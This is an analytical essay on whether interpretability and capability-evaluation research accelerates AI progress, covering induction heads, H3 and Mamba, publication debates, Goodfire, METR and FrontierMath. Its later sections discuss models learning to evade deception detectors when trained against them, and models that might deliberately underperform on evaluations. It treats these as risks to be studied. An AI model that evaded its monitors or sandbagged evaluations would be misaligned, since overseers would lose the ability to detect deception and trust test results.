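Most language models are transformers, and the layers of a transformer contain components called attention heads. At each token, an attention head looks back over the text so far, picks out the tokens that matter and copies information from them. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and now reaches the word "Ada" again, two heads work together to predict "Lovelace":

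1. A head in an early layer marks every token with the identity of the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries the mark "comes after Ada".
2. When "Ada" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, finds the token marked "comes after Ada" and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as most of the in-context learning ability. Switching them off in small models removed much of that ability. The researchers had mainly correlations for large models, and they called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

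Later work supports them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all the induction heads in two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reduced their predictions of made-up sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

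### Hungry Hungry Hippos

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation needed to process *n* tokens grows as *n*². A state-space model, a design borrowed from control engineering, instead processes the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. The computation needed to train it grows only as *n* log *n*. For a text of about 1,000 tokens, *n*² is roughly 100 times *n* log *n*, and for 65,000 tokens it is roughly 4,000 times. But state-space models had always been worse at language.

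Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to know why, and they used two small tests that Olsson and colleagues' work had linked to in-context learning. In the induction head task, a model reads 30 symbols and has to recall the one that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and has to answer "2". These are the scores of models with two layers:

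| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state-space models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and to compare tokens that are far apart. They designed the H3 layer to do both. One part holds the last few tokens, another can store something for the rest of the text, and multiplications between them act as gates. In the example above, one gate lets the 2 into the long-term store when the previous token was "a", and another lets it out when the current token is "a".

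The new layer also did better on ordinary text. Researchers measure this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on the same amount of text, some with two attention layers added:

| Design | No attention | Two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|
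| S4D | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6. H3 without attention closed most of the gap, and the hybrid beat the transformer by one point. The researchers then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

The hybrid results affect how much credit interpretability deserves. Gated State Spaces did badly on both recall tests, but with two attention layers it scored 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid. So 0.8 points of the H3 hybrid's one-point advantage over the transformer were available without H3. Fu and colleagues also called the hybrid's success surprising, so their analysis of recall had evidently not led them to expect it.

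Two months later, a group with several of the same members removed attention altogether in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). They based their design on harder versions of the recall tests, which they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20 percent less training computation. It was 100 times as fast as well-optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens but only twice as fast at 8,000, so its practical advantage was much smaller than its theoretical one.

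### Three routes and a rare disaster

H3 alarmed some safety researchers. In April 2023, partly in response, two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, analyzed whether interpretability researchers should publish their findings. They described three ways the findings might advance capabilities.

The most obvious way interpretability research could advance capabilities is through a direct insight, where an attempt to make a network easier to understand also makes it work better. They knew of no case of this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) has since shown what one might look like. It showed that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text. A developer might conclude that training should start on short texts, though many developers already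 do this to save money.

A finding can also motivate capabilities researchers to try something. Hobbhahn and Chan gave two examples, both papers that cited induction heads as a core motivation, and the researchers behind them had confirmed this. Finally, interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development. If a tool could reliably show whether a model had learned a concept, engineers could adjust the training and check the result much faster.

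Hobbhahn and Chan thought the effects of publishing were heavy-tailed, meaning that most papers have almost no effect and a few have very large effects. This makes past experience a poor guide to the effects of future papers. Suppose that each of 100 papers has a 1 percent chance of bringing powerful AI forward by 100 days. On average, each paper brings it forward by a day, but there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 does any harm. Researchers would then feel reassured, even though the danger had been the same all along. The benefits of publishing are heavy-tailed too, so a run of useless papers does not show that the field will never help safety.

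They did not think one answer could fit every project. Publishing brings in new researchers, gives them credit that employers recognise, and exposes mistakes. They therefore proposed degrees of publication:

1. a private draft for a few trusted people
2. a post on a forum where many readers care about alignment
3. a public preprint
4. a paper at a major conference

Researchers might share a foundational insight into how networks work only as a private draft, but present another example of a known kind of circuit at a conference. The scheme is sensible but can't reliably limit how far work spreads, because a forum post can reach as many people as any conference paper if people share it on social media. It also requires researchers to recognise a foundational insight before anybody has built on it. Olsson and colleagues might not have recognised theirs, since a mechanism for repeating patterns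 does not look much like a way to make language models cheaper.

### Disagreement among safety researchers

Hobbhahn and Chan also collected opinions. Richard Ngo thought it was straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He considered it such a minor worry that he thought people who objected were probably following a moral rule against helping capabilities rather than weighing the effects.

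Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, doubted that interpretability was the right category to worry about, because any basic research on machine learning might also advance capabilities. He pointed out that many techniques for making networks more interpretable make them perform worse, which he considered a reason to publish those techniques. He thought RLHF was a much bigger issue. He also argued that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

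Lucius Bushnaq was the most worried of the four. He thought interpretability had not advanced capabilities because it still worked very badly. He guessed that to detect deception properly, researchers would need to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. People who understood that much could probably build far better models, since developers had found the existing designs largely by guesswork. He wanted safety researchers to set up confidentiality agreements and ways of vetting each other before they needed them.

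Neel Nanda, who had worked on the induction heads paper, was fairly opposed to secrecy. He took direct effects such as the induction heads case seriously, but thought that trying to predict indirect ones would paralyse people. He cared more about which research people chose to do than about where they published it. He wanted the field to value scientific understanding, and said he would be sad if making models better became its high-status work. He also thought new researchers worried far too much about advancing capabilities, since an unsupervised first project was very unlikely to do so.

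At about the same time Nate Soares, who led MIRI, called on interpretability researchers to keep their work closed once it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. He still supported the research, and thought secrecy would hinder a field that needed to grow and was not yet close to such insights. But he expected the field to find serious capability improvements before it became good enough to make a real difference to safety. He suggested a network of people at different organisations who would share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also said that open capabilities research was doing much more damage, and that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start there.

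Ngo and Soares disagree less than it seems, because Ngo was discussing the work of 2023 and Soares mainly that of some later year. They differ mainly on whether the field could stop publishing openly in time. Researchers would have to give up publications, and often career prospects, just as their results became exciting. A network like the one Soares proposed would also include people whose employers build advanced AI, and those people would have to keep useful findings from their own colleagues.

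One commenter thought even the existing work should have stayed private. They admired Anthropic's research on transformers but thought publishing it had probably done harm. Nanda answered that such work attracts talented people into interpretability. The commenter replied that it had also attracted the people who built Hyena, and that invitation-only workshops could recruit researchers with less risk.

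### From H3 to the hybrids of 2025 and 2026

Later in 2023, in a discussion of H3, Chan wrote that various researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances over the years, but that as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or survived scaling up. He found this unsurprising because almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks eventually loses to simpler designs with more computing power, with a few exceptions such as attention. He did not think this proved publishing safe, because a single advance that lasted could have a very large effect.

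In December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced a design called Mamba. Dao had been one of the two lead researchers on H3. Mamba combined a simplified H3 layer with a standard component and made what the model keeps or forgets depend on each token. *Mamba* (2023) reports tests on two artificial tasks. In Selective Copying, the model must copy tokens that appear at random intervals. Older state-space models could copy tokens at fixed intervals by keeping count, regardless of what the tokens were, and the random spacing prevents this. The other task was a version of the induction head task.

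Some widely used models combine Mamba with the transformer, though Mamba did not replace it. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, include versions with nine layers of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, for each layer of attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models also combine Mamba-2 with attention. In Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba used three layers of a related design, Gated DeltaNet, for each layer of attention. But MiniMax, another Chinese company, returned to full attention in its M2 model after finding that alternatives that use less compute did worse on complicated reasoning.

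Later developments have therefore undercut Chan's reassurance. H3's descendants continued to work at larger scales and appear in some of the strongest models with published designs. It is unknown whether the very best models use them, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish those models' designs.

How much of this can interpretability take credit for? Probably not much:

- Associative recall was an old test. Fu and colleagues cite it from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which had nothing to do with interpreting transformers.
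- State-space models had been improving for years for other reasons, and researchers had combined them with attention before H3.
- Much of the speed came from algorithms that make better use of graphics chips. Fu and colleagues developed one of these alongside H3.
- Mamba's main new idea was a response to Selective Copying at least as much as to induction heads.

The work on induction heads gave researchers reason to believe that a tiny recall test could predict how well a model design would handle real language. Such a test is valuable to a university group, which can run it in minutes but can't afford to train many large models. Researchers still use versions of these tests to compare new designs.

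The harm is smaller still because other groups would probably have found similar designs. The computation attention needs grows with *n*², which is expensive for every company that serves long documents or long chains of reasoning, so many groups were looking for something cheaper. A generous guess is that the research on induction heads brought one family of efficient designs forward by a few months. These designs mostly make existing abilities cheaper, so they would have brought powerful AI forward by much less, perhaps days, though nobody has measured this.

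### Whether a clean record means anything

Hobbhahn and Chan thought it likely that interpretability's value for capabilities was proportional to its value for safety, so better tools would help with both. The lack of capability advances from interpretability up to 2023 might then show only that it was too far behind the best models to be useful for anything, and even a record with no harm might not have reassured them. Bushnaq, Soares and Nanda all said something similar.

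This is a good argument against relying on past harmlessness, but it does not show that interpretability will become harmful on balance. The formula that Christiano proposed for the value of a project, safety progress minus X times acceleration, makes this easy to check. If each unit of safety progress always brings *r* units of acceleration, then:

**value = safety progress × (1 − X × r)**

If X is 5 and *r* is 0.1, the value is half of the safety progress, whether the field is young or mature. Success increases both effects but doesn't change which is larger. The sign changes only if X or *r* rises over time, or if the two benefits arrive at different times.

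Soares was concerned that the safety gains could come too late. If the capability gains come first and the safety gains take another ten years of work, powerful AI may arrive in between. Other critics thought *r* was already high because capabilities are easier to improve than alignment and far more people work on them, which makes a general finding about how networks learn more likely to be used in capabilities research. A commenter argued that if capabilities are easy because there are many ways to improve them, one more way adds little, whereas a workable approach to alignment, which has almost none, could help enormously.

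People also disagreed about how likely interpretability researchers are to advance capabilities by accident. One participant argued that they rarely will, because improving on standard training methods is hard even for the many capable people who are trying. A critic pointed to the physicists who studied nuclear fission without meaning to build a weapon. Both points have some force. Most accidental discoveries will be worthless to capabilities researchers, but basic science occasionally gives engineers something they would not have looked for, as the work on induction heads did in a small way.

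Another proposal, from a forum user, was to study models' values and how to change them instead of trying to understand transformers in general. The user argued that such work, if it ever became useful, would mostly help alignment, and gave the example of activation additions, which steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Others replied that targeted work can only help with problems people already know about, and that one reason to seek general understanding is that it might reveal the rest. That is true, but a researcher choosing between two equally promising projects can still prefer the one that is harder to misuse.

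### When analysis is supposed to improve models

By 2025 some interpretability researchers were claiming influence on capabilities as a success. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, defended the field against colleagues who thought it had produced nothing useful. He listed improvements that he credited to interpretability, including H3 and another efficient design called BASED. His oldest example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to visualise what an image classifier responds to and used it to design a classifier that set a new standard on ImageNet. Ten years later, Chan said he knew of no case where interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. The 2013 work was such a case, though Zeiler and Fergus were not doing safety research.

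Potts defines interpretability broadly, to include any sustained study of how networks behave, such as the work that led to better ways of representing word positions in transformers. That definition covers a great deal of ordinary machine learning research, so his list is little evidence of what would happen if safety researchers stopped publishing their work on circuits.

Potts was much less confident about safety. His example was the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knew, interpretability played no part. Potts said he still had no safety success story to point to, and he advised the field to improve more models and to diversify away from safety. For a critic who counts better models as a harm, this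 is close to the worst case, because interpretability is already improving models without a safety success to show for it. Potts did not count better models as a harm.

Nanda, who by then led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had also lowered his expectations. Introducing an interview with him, the podcaster Robert Wiblin wrote that Nanda now considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead, because he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In early December 2025, Nanda's team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which described a move away from reverse-engineering whole models. The team would work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", problems in today's models that stand in for the ones that matter later. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting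 a model or reading its chain of thought. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model knew that people were testing it, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

The change makes one danger less likely. Bushnaq and Soares feared that researchers would come to understand networks well enough to build much better ones, and a leading team no longer expected to reach that level soon. But proxy tasks create a different pressure. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once researchers judge interpretability by how well it performs against methods that ignore a model's insides, they pursue better scores at the expense of understanding. In 2023 Nanda had said he did not want a field whose goal was to make a number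 go up. His team's numbers are about safety, which is an important difference, but a tool that makes a model do what developers want on a safety task can usually make it do other things they want.

### Using interpretability in training

Goodfire, an interpretability company, based its business plan on that possibility. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers usually train a model, test it, and adjust the training if they dislike the result. McGrath wants them to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts it keeps.

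McGrath's example is a text in which someone does mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can break the planned change to the model into parts with labels such as "pirate speech". Simply deleting the pirate part fails because training keeps pushing the model towards pirate speech, and the model learns it another way. McGrath says other algorithms can separate the two lessons, though he admits they work only for fairly simple behaviours so far.

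Success would almost certainly raise capabilities. McGrath compares the change to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering, and expects "a dramatically better return to scale" from computing power. He also hopes that models will learn from a sentence of expert advice, which carries much more information than a score. Goodfire concedes premise 1 of the externality objection but says that better control of what models learn justifies the gain in capabilities.

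Critics also objected that training models against interpretability tools could ruin the tools as safety tests. Hobbhahn and Chan had briefly raised this in 2023. If developers train models to pass a deception detector, the models may learn to deceive in ways it doesn't detect. Safety researchers had warned against training on chains of thought for the same reason. Some call training a model against the tools that monitor its thinking "the most forbidden technique".

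Training models against a deception detector can make fewer of them deceptive and still lead a developer to release more deceptive models. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 models are deceptive and a detector catches 9 of them. If the developer discards those 9, it releases one deceptive model. Now suppose the developer first trains all the models against the detector, and six of the 10 become honest, but the detector catches only one of the remaining four. The developer then releases three deceptive models. If the developer would have released every model regardless of what the detector found, however, the training is a clear improvement, because it reduces the number of deceptive models released from 10 to four.

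Goodfire's answer relies partly on an experiment with hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Its researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect them. They then used the probe's output as a reward in reinforcement learning. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, which training could not alter, so the model could not earn the reward just by changing its own internal activity. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, adds that the probe also steers the model while it is in use. Goodfire says that interpretability-informed training halved hallucinations in one language model, and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model.

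This is encouraging evidence about hallucinations, but weaker evidence about deception, where a capable model might have a reason to keep its activity hard to read. McGrath acknowledges that the general problem is unsolved. He suggests training with interpretability tools that need few resources and testing with different ones that need more. But he notes that the most successful tools are built on shared assumptions about how models represent information, so a model that learns to evade one may evade others.

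The day after McGrath's essay appeared, Satya Benson started a discussion of it, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*. One participant agreed that some ways of linking interpretability to a reward make everything worse, but thought that good ways probably exist and that finding them would take theoretical work very different from Goodfire's. A day later, Nanda defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argued that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he saw no fundamental reason why developers should be allowed to use a model's outputs for this but never its internals. He thought internals might make some goals easier to specify, such as that a model should not behave well only because it knows people are watching. He also thought it was not yet settled whether interpretability was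 useful as a test, since he did not trust any existing lie detector.

Nanda thought some versions were riskier than others. A developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably train a new one afterwards, but a developer who keeps updating the probe during training will eventually produce a model that no such probe works on. He also guessed that using the technique purely for capabilities, such as making a model write tidier code, would do less damage to safety tests than using it to make a model safe. If he is right, the two complaints against Goodfire apply most strongly to different uses, because the uses that do less damage to safety tests are the ones that mainly advance capabilities.

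The participants then discussed who would use the technique. Nanda thought that adding it to a leading company's training system would be so much trouble that nobody would do it without a large benefit. A commenter estimated that the changes would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that the version with a probe as a reward would be only "fairly annoying". McGrath said that leading AI companies were unlikely to be Goodfire's main customers, since there are few of them and they could easily copy its methods. He said he would not endorse using the technique in a frontier training run without a strong solution to the testing problem, and that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. But he declined to promise never to sell to those companies, because even a good alignment technique is useless if developers don't use it when it matters.

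One critic was partly reassured but still could not see how investors expected to make their money back if not from frontier training, and thought a leading company might buy Goodfire. Another expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody had already shown that it teaches models to hide things, and he thought the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda replied that this effect would be easy to show if it were real, and that he would probably give the experiment to a trainee. The first critic also wanted somebody to measure the effect, but did not think Goodfire should do it.

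## Capability evaluations, 2023 to 2026

A capability evaluation tests what a model or agent can do. Safety researchers mostly use these tests to look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or doing AI research unaided, because they want companies and governments to know about these abilities before somebody uses them. Interpretability researchers may never find anything that helps a developer, but evaluators measure the abilities that developers are trying to improve.

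A good test can speed up the work of making models more capable, even though testing a model does not itself improve it. Developers can run the test on ten slightly different experimental models, keep the best one and repeat, which is much faster than waiting for customers' opinions. Evaluators also try to find the most a model can do by using better prompts, tools and further training, a process called elicitation, and anyone who reads how they did it can do the same. Impressive results also attract investors. And now that companies use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, a test can double as a training exercise. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes in a discussion of its own methods that developers can train on anything a computer can grade automatically.

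### What ARC Evals kept back

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. In 2023 the team tested agents built on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude to learn whether they were close to being catastrophically dangerous. Around the start of August, it published a description of the tests but left out the transcripts, the details of the agents and a detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. For each task, it gave only the number of agents that had succeeded. One forum commenter had worried that companies would compete for the best score, and a member of the team pointed out that this way of reporting results made models harder to compare.

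Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more. He explained why in July 2023 at the team's request, speaking only for himself. He argued that underestimating AI systems was dangerous. A company that underestimates its model will spend too little on protecting it from theft, because the damage a thief could do depends on what the model can do. It may also wrongly assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. He added that governments and company leaders tend to react to abilities they can see. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

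He expected a much smaller effect on the speed of progress. The people pushing hardest for progress worked with these models constantly and already knew what they could do, so published results mostly informed outsiders. Those people were also short of chips and trained staff, which limited what extra enthusiasm could achieve. Recent gains had come mainly from larger and more efficient models, and developers did not need to know the old model's weaknesses in detail to build a larger one. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5–10 times the harm from the acceleration.

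### Half a day back

Christiano put the cost so low partly because of overhang. He guessed that for each day by which better agents sped up AI now, the world would get half a day back later, since companies would already have made the easiest improvements. He also guessed that a later day was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and more people would be working on the problem. If the value of a day now is 1, the sum is:

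**net effect = (days regained later × value of a later day) − 1**

With his guesses, this is (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 0. Powerful AI still arrives half a day sooner, but the world is no worse off, because it has traded one day for half a day that is twice as useful.

Christiano was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 for the days regained. For the value of a later day, he wrote that it would in many cases be much more than twice as high. The table covers his range, with the value of a later day at 1, 2 and 4:

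| Days regained for each day lost | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Even with the value of a later day fixed at 2, his results range from a loss of a full day to a gain of most of a day, so acceleration might be harmless, but the calculation can't establish that.

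The number of days regained can also be negative. If every kind of progress happened a day earlier, powerful AI would arrive exactly a day earlier, so the average number of days regained across all kinds of progress must be zero. Christiano thought the number was positive for neglected areas such as agents and well below zero for improvements in chips. He did not extend the calculation to AI as a whole. He thought the world would have been safer if somebody had built GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, because further progress would then have been harder to make and easier to regulate. But he expected further acceleration in 2023 to do net harm.

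Critics reject several of the inputs. Some think, as Habryka did about ChatGPT, that investment attracts more investment, which would make the first number negative. Others might say that later days are worth no more than today's, because most useful policy work comes from altruists who would do it however capable AI systems were. Christiano found this objection implausible, since policy research had already grown and improved as AI advanced. He favoured sharing partly because he considered agents a safer kind of AI. Habryka rejected that claim, but still guessed that publishing information about capabilities was good overall.

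Christiano's ratio of 5–10 depends partly on the same inputs. If he assumed that overhang cancels nine tenths of the harm from acceleration, someone who expects it to cancel none will estimate ten times as much net harm, and the benefit will at best equal the harm. Christiano did not say how much his ratio depended on overhang, so a reader who disagrees with him about overhang cannot simply adopt the ratio.

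One commenter asked instead what people would have tried anyway. Somebody had recently set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. If the public is about to build such agents, an evaluator does no harm by trying a similar one first under controlled conditions, but might do harm by building a much better one or building it much sooner. This is the replaceability test again, so the quality of the evaluators' own agents matters.

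### How much do evaluators add?

Evaluators cannot avoid elicitation altogether, for three reasons that METR gives in its guidelines. Thieves or employees might retrain a model, users might discover clever prompts, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test even though it kept most of the relevant abilities. METR therefore asks evaluators to work out why a model fails. Some failures, such as a refusal on ethical grounds or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Evaluators should fix these or count the attempt as a success. If the model reasons badly about a difficult technical idea, they should try to improve it on practice tasks and then accept whatever failures remain. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically.

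Developers would want a list of what is holding a model back and how to fix it, but whether the list adds anything depends on how much progress they have already made without it. In March 2024, METR published a relevant measurement, for which it ran a series of agents on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers and hard science questions. The simplest agent could only run commands and write reasoning. The most elaborate had tools for browsing, editing files and using images, and at every step it generated eight possible actions and took the one that a reward model scored highest. METR had trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings.

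With the simplest agent, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks. The June 2023 version, after OpenAI's post-training (further training to follow instructions and use tools), succeeded on 30 percent. METR gives the gain as 26 percentage points, presumably from unrounded figures. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent produced a gain of about the same size. METR's own improvements to the agent, which represented roughly a year of development, raised the score by 8 points to 38 percent, but this gain was not statistically significant.

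This is fairly good evidence that METR was not giving OpenAI much that it lacked. Even if the 8 points were real, they were less than a third of what OpenAI had achieved by itself. METR's work might have helped hobbyists more. METR published the code for its simplest agent, which did noticeably better than two popular open-source agents using the same model.

But the experiment may have overstated the effect of post-training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and chose tasks partly because agents of this strength had some success on them. Other limits may have made the effect look too small. METR could retrain GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service for customers, which allowed supervised training but not reinforcement learning. Few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities, where developers might have left more room for easy gains.

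METR expected that substantial gains were still possible, and it was right. Six months later OpenAI released o1, and reinforcement learning on long chains of thought improved performance far more than anything METR had tried. So evaluators with limited access probably add little to capabilities, but they can also miss most of what a model could be trained to do, which makes their tests less reliable.

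### Weak tests and strong tests

In a 2025 forum discussion, a critic argued that evaluators face a dilemma. If they elicit too little of a model's capability, they miss dangerous abilities and create false confidence. If they elicit it as well as the best developers do, and in public, they compete with those developers to make AI more capable. The critic thought METR's work was bad for this reason, and that commercial programming agents such as Cursor and Claude Code showed how much good engineering around a model could add to its abilities.

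Others doubted that the engineering added so much. One participant pointed out that Claude Opus 4 solved 67 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, with only a command line, and 74 percent in a better set-up. The same participant thought that waiting six months for a better model might help more than having the best agent software from three years in the future. Another guessed that using vast amounts of computing on each answer could show abilities that would otherwise appear 6–12 months later, though at an impractical price.

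If those guesses are right, a weak test is wrong by months rather than years, and evaluators can allow for the error. METR recommends adding a safety margin for later improvements. It also has a rule of counting easily fixed failures as successes, so evaluators do not have to do all the elicitation themselves. The critic replied that being unable to name an untapped ability today should reassure nobody, since people had found many new uses for models over the previous three years. Reasoning models support this reply, because they showed that a margin based on last year's methods can be much too small. Another commenter added that a sufficiently advanced model might deliberately hold back, which a safety margin based on ordinary failures would not allow for.

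The dilemma also depends on the assumption that strong elicitation has to be public. Evaluators could elicit capabilities as well as they can and publish only the scores, much as ARC Evals did in 2023. Developers would then have less to copy, but outsiders would have to trust that the evaluators were competent.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 25.2 percent on the test, up from a previous best of 2.0 percent. At the same time, Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the test. According to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems still did not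 know about this support. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

Meyer (2025) covered the dispute for Fortune on 21 January 2025 in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Epoch AI explained its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except those to a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it admitted that it had not done so systematically.

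Epoch AI's staff said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Many critics were more concerned about testing. A few hundred problems add little to a company's training data, but a company that has the answers can test every experimental model as often as it likes. If Epoch AI had kept the answers to itself, OpenAI would have received only occasional scores for finished models, which are much less useful for deciding what to try next. Critics also thought some of the mathematicians had meant to help build a warning system for dangerous AI.

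The 50 held-out solutions protect against only one kind of misuse. If OpenAI trained its models on the other problems, the models would probably do much better on those than on the held-out ones. But if it used the problems to choose between training methods, its models would become better at mathematics in general, and scores on both sets would rise together. People who fear acceleration worry about this second use, and nobody could distinguish its effect from progress that would have happened anyway by looking at the scores alone.

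OpenAI could probably have bought similar problems elsewhere. A forum user estimated that the problems cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is small for OpenAI, and it could have hired mathematicians directly. The public would have learned nothing from a private test, so the capability gain was easier to replace than the public benefit. This makes Epoch AI's defence against the externality objection reasonable. Its defence of giving OpenAI access to the solutions is weaker, because the public did not need OpenAI to have them, though Epoch AI had approached several other funders first and may not have had a better offer. The complaint that Epoch AI misled contributors does not depend on these arguments, because contributors were entitled to decide for themselves whether to help OpenAI.

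### Mechanize

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, announced a company called Mechanize. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, and Barnett has since argued publicly for faster AI. They planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would help developers automate all ordinary work. Like an evaluation, a simulated workplace consists of tasks and a way to score them. Developers use the scores to judge a model in an evaluation and to change it in training.

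Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor". Others replied that the founders had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk, and that Epoch AI had set out to understand AI trends, not to campaign for safety. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that he had become more sceptical of AI risk and on balance supported faster development, while his colleagues held a range of views. Critics were also unhappy that donors concerned about AI safety had helped pay for the founders' earlier work. Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows that the largest of those donors has kept funding the organisation.

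How much of Mechanize's effect should count against Epoch AI depends on what the founders would otherwise have done. They believed automation would be hugely beneficial, and they might have started a similar company after working somewhere else. Developers could also buy training tasks from other suppliers. Still, the episode shows an externality that careful publication cannot prevent. Evaluators become good at turning real work into tasks that a computer can score, and they can take this skill to a company that sells training data.

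### The time-horizon graph

METR's best-known work is a graph that it published in March 2025. To make it, METR timed or estimated how long skilled people need for a wide range of tasks, mostly in software, from a few seconds to more than eight hours. It then tested models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results. The usual form of the curve is:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^β)**

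A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. The model usually finishes much faster. The parameter β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds on 33 percent of tasks twice as long as its horizon and on 75 percent of tasks one third as long as its horizon. METR found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

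In *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, METR's David Rein said METR takes these measurements to get early notice of when AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI. After that point, he said, progress might become too fast for anyone to check new systems properly. He thought METR would be a lot more concerned by a horizon of about 40 hours, a week of work, though he was unsure what any given horizon would mean in practice.

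Investors also used the graph. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in its *2026* that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks. Citing METR's trend, it projected that by 2034 agents would "work reliably" on tasks that take an expert a full year. But METR's horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. METR warned the same month that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, and that people cannot necessarily hand over every task shorter than a model's horizon. It had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of under two hours to more than twenty.

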